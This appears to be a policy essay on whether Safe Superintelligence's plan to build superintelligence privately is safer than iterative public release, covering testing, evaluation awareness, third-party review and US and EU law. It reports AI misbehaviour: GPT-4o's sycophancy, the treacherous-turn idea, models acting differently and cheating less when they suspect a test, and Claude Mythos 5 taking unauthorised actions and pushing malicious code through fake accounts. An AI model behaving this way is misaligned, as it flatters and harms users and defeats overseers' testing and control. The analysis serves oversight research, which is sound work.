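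The Comet, the first jet airliner, fits Patel's argument well. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue in the cabin. The manufacturer had tested for fatigue, but on a section of cabin that it had earlier strained well beyond normal pressure. That strain had unintentionally made the metal last longer, so the test overestimated how long the cabins of planes in service would last.

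Sutskever conceded much of this to Patel. He now places more weight on incremental release. He also expects his system to learn partly on the job, so SSI couldn't finish it before release.

### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o shows how a fault can get through testing and come to light in use. The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and the company described what happened fairly candidly in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

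OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI found that the model was also validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. The withdrawal took about a day.

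The update had been through several checks:

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation, general usefulness | Good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
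| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The expert testers came closest to catching it, but OpenAI launched anyway because the test scores and the users' reactions were good.

The small trial is the most awkward evidence for defenders of iterative deployment to explain, because real people used the model and the trial still didn't reveal the fault. People like flattery, so somebody who hears that their business plan is brilliant has little reason to press the thumbs-down button. The fault became obvious once users showed their conversations to other people, who could see how bad the advice was.

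Public use had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. SSI has no such ratings, so it would probably not have made this particular mistake.

OpenAI could also have found the fault in private. It said afterwards that it would include sycophancy in the tests a model has to pass before launch, but it learned to test for this only after the public had used the model. In a straight shot, SSI's staff and advisers would have to think of every such test themselves.

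### Failures too large to learn from

A lab can learn from a failure only if people can still correct it afterwards, which was true in Patel's examples but may not be true of AI. The Comet crashes were terrible, but airlines could ground the remaining aircraft and investigators could study the wreckage.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that however much a lab practises on weak AI, its methods have to work the first time it has a system able to overpower the people correcting it. They compare superintelligence to a space probe. Engineers can test a probe's parts on the ground, but they find out whether all their assumptions were right only after launch, when they can't bring it back for repairs.

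Good behaviour in a weak system might also be poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak because cooperation serves its purposes, then stops once it is strong enough to win. A long record of safe public use would look the same whether a system shared its makers' aims or was waiting until it was stronger. Even a model with no such plan could behave well for years only because it had never been able to do anything very harmful.

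In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones.

Some harms also can't be undone. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within a day because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A lab that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and withdrawing a model doesn't eliminate a pathogen that somebody has already made with its help.

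Even failures that society survives can be fatal for individuals. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations, a problem it learned about through public use while users and their families bore the harm.

These are good objections to relying on public use, but they give little support to SSI's approach. If the first superintelligence has to work the first time, that applies to SSI too, and SSI would have had less practice with the public than anyone. For this argument to support the straight shot, SSI would have to show that it can learn enough in private to make the first attempt safe.

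### What the public would find

Public use is best at revealing misuse. A few dozen testers can try to trick a model into helping with a crime, but they can't match the ingenuity and patience of everyone on the internet who wants to do the same. Public use also reveals rare faults. Suppose a model does something alarming once in a million conversations. A lab that tries 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. OpenAI said in the spring of 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. If each of them had one conversation, it would happen about 500 times.

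But a lab can produce very large numbers of conversations by itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including tests, training exercises and other internal logs, for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during a test. An earlier, narrower search had found three, and further checking turned up a fourth, from January 2026. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the test wrongly and Claude had a real connection.

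So a lab without customers has enough material, but it lacks people who bring their own problems and misunderstandings to the system and complain when something goes wrong. Anthropic had the evidence of the January break-in for months before it knew where to look.

Public use is much less likely to reveal a fault that a system has reason to hide. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being checked may behave just as well with customers, who are also watching it. Public use exposes such a fault only if the model behaves differently when it believes the stakes are real and somebody notices.

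### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the danger to a problem in psychology, where people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A model might underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or seem to share its makers' aims, so that they release it or leave its values unchanged. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a model that had cooperated in testing might later collect passwords or resist being shut down.

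By late 2026 this had become a practical problem for anyone testing a frontier model. On December 2 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings from its tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs in one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some "faster than we anticipated".

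A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and it might behave the same either way. But in the worst case, a figure like 96% would make most of a test worthless. Suppose a model sabotages one task in ten when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspected a test in 96% of 500 scenarios, only the other 20 could reveal the fault. The lab should expect to see two acts of sabotage instead of the 50 it would otherwise expect, and it would have about a one-in-eight chance of seeing none.

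Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity and linked awareness of being tested to something Mythos 5.2 chose to do in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes Anthropic for saying little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

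An outside researcher had tried to measure the effect the day before. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the general release of the same model, cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with a tempting way to cheat. When the researcher added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it "very tentative". The researcher could run the test within days of the launch because Fable 5.2 was publicly available, whereas nobody outside SSI could do the same with an SSI model.

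Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. In repeat experiments it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

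A lab therefore can't assume that a model behaves only slightly better or worse in real use than in tests. AISI and Anthropic both studied the same incident, but they disagree about why newer Claude models did better when the researchers repeated this exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether the models were better trained or more aware of being tested, so the two groups haven't settled whether the improvement was real.

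A lab with customers can at least compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary work, and treat a large difference as a warning. SSI could make that comparison only with use by its own staff. If the system is as capable as SSI hopes, it will presumably be very good at recognising a test.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic has made the most detailed public attempt to argue that its models are safe enough, in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report addresses the possibility that a model has harmful aims that nobody has detected. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately used harmful training, the way it trained the models in question, and its tests of their behaviour. The report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks and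 that their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow.

METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July was low. It believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

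The review was fairly light because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A deeper investigation might have reassured METR or alarmed it. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version had already led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

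METR called the risk low mainly because it judged Anthropic's system too weak to cause a catastrophe. SSI will not be able to argue that about a superintelligence. It would have to rely on safeguards and on evidence about the system's aims, which are the parts of Anthropic's case that METR found lacking.

SSI would also have no record of public use to cite if it had to argue that its system was safe before releasing it. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was low, but would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

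More access doesn't necessarily settle the matter. In November METR published a study for which Anthropic had shared far more private data, this time on the danger of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR explained in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

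SSI's defenders can reply that all of this concerns today's methods, and that Sutskever is looking for better ones. If SSI came to understand why a system generalises as it does, it might be able to predict the system's behaviour instead of sampling it in tests. That would answer most of METR's worries. But SSI would have to confirm that its understanding was correct by testing its predictions, preferably in situations its own researchers hadn't chosen.

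### Between private testing and public release

A lab doesn't have to choose between keeping its system entirely to itself and giving it to everyone.

A lab can bring in outside testers without releasing anything. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that the models write before answering. The arrangement doesn't require a lab to have customers, so SSI could join the next round.

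Such reviews may suit a lab like SSI better than the usual kind, which happens just before a company releases a model. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that reviewing a whole company periodically looks "much more promising" for finding misaligned models than examining one model at its launch. A lab that never launches anything would never trigger the usual review, however powerful its internal systems became. UK AISI noted a similar problem that autumn in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), writing that risks now appear earlier, while a lab is still developing a system.

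Outside testers have limits, though. METR (2026) had 10 business days to run its own tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. A few months earlier, METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. SSI's testers would have the same trouble with a much more capable system.

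A lab can also release its system to a small group of users. This finds more faults than private testing but far fewer than a public launch. If 1,000 people each have ten conversations a day for a month, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of them will encounter a fault that appears once in a million conversations. With 10,000 people, the chance rises to 95%. The GPT-4o trial suggests that the lab should ask some people to read other users' conversations, because users who receive bad advice may be delighted with it.

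Small groups would suit a system that learns on the job. SSI could let its "superintelligent 15-year-old" learn one job in one hospital, then stop it learning and test it again before giving it more work. SSI would have to keep repeating this, because each finding that the system was safe would cover only what it had learned so far. That would be slow, and SSI would lose some of the benefit of having many copies learn different jobs at once. But the early mistakes would happen where someone was watching for them.

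The easiest option is to learn from other labs' releases. SSI can read OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, study models whose weights are public, and add a test for every reported fault. This makes staying private less of a handicap than it would be if SSI were the only lab, as long as rivals keep releasing the weaker systems that SSI won't. The more SSI's technical approach differs from its rivals', the less it can learn about its own models' faults by studying theirs.

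## Who can hold a lab without customers to its promise

SSI's promise to wait is a statement on its own website, and the company can change it at any time. No customer has bought anything because of it. Investors are the only outsiders with an obvious legal interest in what SSI has told them, and they would probably welcome an early launch. The promise therefore gives little assurance unless someone else could stop SSI from releasing a system too soon or building a dangerous one in private.

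### Investors

When SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024, Gross told Reuters that it wanted backers who would accept "a couple of years" of research and development, or until about September 2026, before it had anything to sell (Reuters report in Business Day, 2024).

In late August 2026, Globes reported an estimate, without saying whose, that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards launching a product. In the same article, Globes also expected a launch within days, and none came, so the report is weak evidence. But the timing fits what Gross had said, and investors who expected to wait two years might well have started asking questions.

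How hard investors can push depends on contracts that SSI hasn't published. They may have board seats or vetoes over some decisions. They can also refuse to fund the next round, which is probably their strongest threat, because the money SSI has raised would not keep it near the frontier for long. Venture funds usually have to return their investors' money after about ten years. A fund that bought SSI shares in 2024 would want to sell by about 2034, but Sutskever's forecast for superhuman learning runs from 2030 to 2045. The fund could sell its shares without SSI releasing anything if it found a buyer who still believed in the company.

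Abram Brown, an editor at the technology news site The Information, hoped the backers of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had the sense to see their money as "a philanthropic donation, not an investment for economic gain". SSI has never described the money that way. Its founding statement calls its investors "aligned" with its goal, but Fortune (2024) noted that the company hadn't said whether it would cap their returns or how they would earn any.

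A profit cap might not help much anyway. Weiss (2026), in a law review article on AI company governance, finds that such caps are often ineffective or easy to get around, especially when shareholders have strategic aims. Nvidia is that kind of shareholder, and capping its returns would not reduce its interest in selling SSI more chips.

### Meta's offer and Gross's departure

In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI. SSI refused, and Meta then recruited Gross, according to Neowin's *Ilya Sutskever officially named Safe Superintelligence CEO, shuts down acquisition rumors* (2025). Gross, who had been SSI's chief executive and responsible for fundraising and compute, left on June 29. Four days later Sutskever told staff and investors that he was taking over as chief executive and that Levy was now president. He wrote that SSI was "flattered" by other companies' attention but was "focused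 on seeing our work through".

SSI's refusal to sell is the best evidence so far that it will turn down money to stick to its plan. Investors had valued the company at $32 billion two months earlier, and a sale would have made its founders and staff very rich before they had released anything.

But the episode also showed that a lab without customers could escape its promise by being sold. If Meta had bought SSI, Meta would have decided when to release SSI's work, and nothing on SSI's website would have bound it. Outsiders don't know whether Sutskever alone, the board, or the shareholders rejected the offer, so they can't tell whether SSI would refuse a better one after a bad year. The founder who had explained the long wait to investors now works for a company that releases products.

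### Who controls SSI

Reuters reported in 2024 that SSI has "a regular for-profit structure", unlike OpenAI. Little else is publicly known about how SSI is governed. It has not published the names of its directors, its investors' voting rights or any limits on selling the company, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has the power to outvote Sutskever.

The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/031* (2026) lists SSI's logo for research, consultancy and "artificial intelligence as a service", with software for thinking "beyond the level of human intelligence". The filing keeps open the option of selling something, but it doesn't show that SSI is about to, because companies routinely claim more uses than they plan.

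SSI's promise depends on Sutskever if he controls the company, and on its investors' patience if they do. When Patel asked Sutskever whether he still meant to keep the promise, he answered "Maybe." Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too, but anyone can read in its share-offering documents that a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the company's directors.

### What happened when OpenAI's board acted

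One candidate is a powerful, independent board like the one OpenAI had in 2023. That nonprofit board controlled the company and owed nothing to investors, whose returns OpenAI had capped. This structure was meant to let directors put the mission ahead of profit.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its compute, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter too. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

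The evidence is mixed on whether this was a fight between safety and profit, as Globes and many others describe it. According to OpenAI's summary of a later investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the board didn't have the information it needed to judge the company's safety.

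The dispute at OpenAI is good evidence that directors with full legal authority can lose within a week if the staff and the main supplier oppose them. Customers played little part in it. The dispute is weaker evidence about whether a board can block a dangerous product.

SSI has no customers, but it has staff with valuable shares, rivals who would hire them, and a chipmaker that has invested in it. Its directors might be in an even weaker position than OpenAI's were. SSI's technical team reports to Sutskever, and investors backed the company largely because of him. If the board dismissed him to enforce the promise, the company might lose much of its staff and its investors' support.

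Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that its investors, at the scale of capital it needed, required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Some of its current and former employees had already argued in an open letter that June that such structures were not enough. The letter, quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly, said that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this sufficiently.

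A public official had more success than the directors. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* (Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, 2025) reported that this avoided a possible conflict with Delaware's attorney general, who oversees nonprofits registered there, and that she implied she had helped bring about the change. OpenAI's staff could not take away her authority by threatening to resign. SSI is an ordinary company, so no attorney general has the job of protecting its mission.

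Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discuss requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee for security and safety. OpenAI already has one that can halt the release of a model. SSI has no releases to halt, so such a committee there would also need authority over training and internal use.

### What American law requires of a lab with no revenue

Two American states have laws written for frontier labs. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of any company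 that controls it.

SSI could easily pass the first threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. If SSI spent $1 billion a year on H100s, it could reach that total in about seven weeks. SSI hasn't disclosed whether it has trained anything that large.

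The table is based on the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, which rewrote the RAISE Act. The last column assumes a lab that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has no revenue or corporate parent.

| Duty | California | New York | The lab with no revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Large developers | Exempt |
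| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Large developers | Exempt |
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | Only once it releases one |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments on release | Large developers | Large developers | Exempt |
| Report critical safety incidents | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | Must report, but faces no fine under these laws |
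| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All | All | Must comply, but faces no fine under these laws |
| Protect whistleblowers | All | Not in this law | Must comply in California |
| Name everyone who owns 5% or more | Not in this law | Large private developers | Exempt |

New York's RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SSI's offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so the act may not apply to it until it has users in New York.

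The duty to report incidents is the most useful of these for overseeing a secretive lab, because it covers internal use. But most incidents count only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. SSI would not have to report that a thief had copied its model weights if no one was hurt, or that its model had done alarmingly well on a test of bioweapons knowledge. Even if no one was hurt, however, SSI would have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services if the model tricked staff in order to escape their monitoring, provided this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The public would not see the report, only the anonymous, combined information that the office will publish once a year.

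SSI could ignore the duty without risking the law's civil penalty, which applies only to large developers. California's attorney general might be able to use a more general law against unlawful business practices, but would first need to find out about the incident.

The whistleblower rules are stronger, because an employee can enforce them in court. They protect staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report evidence of a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If such a report contributed to SSI's decision to punish an employee, SSI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway. SSI works on safety and capabilities together, so a fair number of its roughly 50 employees might qualify. The rules don't protect someone who goes to a journalist, and they probably don't protect staff in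 Tel Aviv. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly, lawmakers removed protection for contractors from the bill.

The biggest gap appears on the day SSI first releases something. Suppose it launches a superintelligence in March 2030 and earns $10 billion by December. Because it had no revenue in 2029, it would not count as a large developer until January 2031. On launch day it would have to publish its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions, but nothing about catastrophic risk. If Meta had bought SSI in 2025, SSI would have counted as a large developer from the day California's law took effect.

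Lawmakers had considered rules that would have covered SSI. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to set up safety programmes before training models that cost at least $100 million in compute. New York's original RAISE Act also used a $100 million compute threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the state then defined large developers by revenue instead of compute. An earlier draft of California's current law would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final text does not include them.

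California's lawmakers used revenue because they wanted to spare small companies that were behind the frontier. Revenue is a decent measure of size for most start-ups, but a poor one for a company with billions of dollars and nothing to sell. The law provides a way to correct this. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions so that "large" covers "well-resourced frontier developers", and SSI is well resourced by any ordinary standard.

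Even the full set of duties wouldn't let either state forbid a lab from building something. A large developer has to follow a framework that it writes itself and can change if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which was about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. When a lab is exempt, the public mainly loses information.

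### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model has to test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab without revenue could still be fined.

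But these duties depend on placing a model on the European market, for money or for free. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and models built and used solely for scientific research. A lab can lose the exemption by testing in real-world conditions. If SSI tested a learning system in a German hospital before launch, it probably couldn't call that private research.

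Internal use also falls mostly outside the Act. Its introductory recitals excuse a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. SSI could use a model in Palo Alto to design its successor for years without having any obligations under the Act. But one duty might arise earlier, because a provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which it often knows before training ends. SSI could reply that it isn't yet a provider, because it has no plans to release the model in Europe.

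At launch, Europe would require a full safety assessment of SSI's first model, while California and New York would require a short list of facts. Before launch, none of the three would require SSI to show anyone that it was being careful.

Governments can also order a model shut off, as happened to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. To shut off a private model, officials would first have to know that it existed and why it was dangerous.

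### Who gets to look inside

Anyone can inspect a released model. Users can post its worst answers, journalists can check the company's claims, and researchers can run experiments the company never thought of. Business customers can also switch to another provider. Outsiders learn about a private model only through staff leaks or what the lab chooses to show.

In late 2026 the two largest American start-ups began giving outsiders a closer look at their unreleased work. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

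OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agrees its scope with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic's approach of letting one group look widely seems better for finding a problem nobody has thought to look for, while OpenAI's approach of giving four groups narrower jobs seems better for getting more than one opinion.

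The comparison with bank examiners is too generous to both companies. Examiners work for the government, and the bank can't make them leave. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and it can criticise a training run but not stop it.

SSI has announced no arrangement of this kind. As of November 26, its updates page listed only funding, leadership changes and compute deals, according to FutureSearch (2026). Nvidia looked at SSI's research before investing, which suggests that SSI can show its work to an outsider without its secrets leaking. An evaluator would need to see the models and the safety tests, which are less sensitive than whatever persuaded Nvidia that the research was worth scaling.

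### Terms that would make the promise credible

Other labs have tried parts of what SSI would need.

| Term | Who has something like it | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| A published test for "safe" | Anthropic, OpenAI and ten other companies have frameworks, of varying strictness | Nothing published |
| An outside judge | Anthropic and OpenAI have embedded evaluators, without a veto | Nothing announced |
| Investor agreements that permit delay | OpenAI once did; Anthropic's founders and trust can outvote investors | Terms not public |

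A test for "safe" would have to specify which results would make SSI stop, and SSI would have to apply it before using a model to build the next one, not only before release. No test available today could establish that a superintelligence is safe, but SSI could still publish what it would count as failure. For example, it could commit to stop training if its model deceived its researchers in more than a stated share of trials, and to resume only once it understood why. Outsiders could argue about the figure, and would notice if SSI later raised it.

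Sutskever has unintentionally made the case for an outside judge. GZERO reported that he wants AI to be safe in the sense of "nuclear safety". In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a reactor is safe to run, and the company that builds it has to convince the commission before loading any fuel.

SSI could give somebody comparable power without waiting for a law. Some governments that sold off state companies kept a single "golden share" that let them block certain decisions. SSI could issue one to an independent body, with a veto over releasing a model, using it to build a successor, and selling the company. The veto over a sale matters because a buyer like Meta could otherwise discard the other safeguards. No frontier lab has gone this far. Anthropic's trust comes closest, but it chooses directors and doesn't rule on particular models.

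Investor agreements may be the hardest of these terms to keep. OpenAI told the early backers of its for-profit arm to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", almost the same advice Brown later gave SSI's investors. That arrangement lasted until OpenAI needed more money than such backers would provide. SSI's agreements would have to rule out any deadline for revenue and any right to force a launch, and SSI would have to publish those clauses so that outsiders could rely on them. SSI will probably need another large investment before it has a product. It will get those clauses much more easily while it still has Nvidia's money, because new backers can demand more if it is running short of cash.
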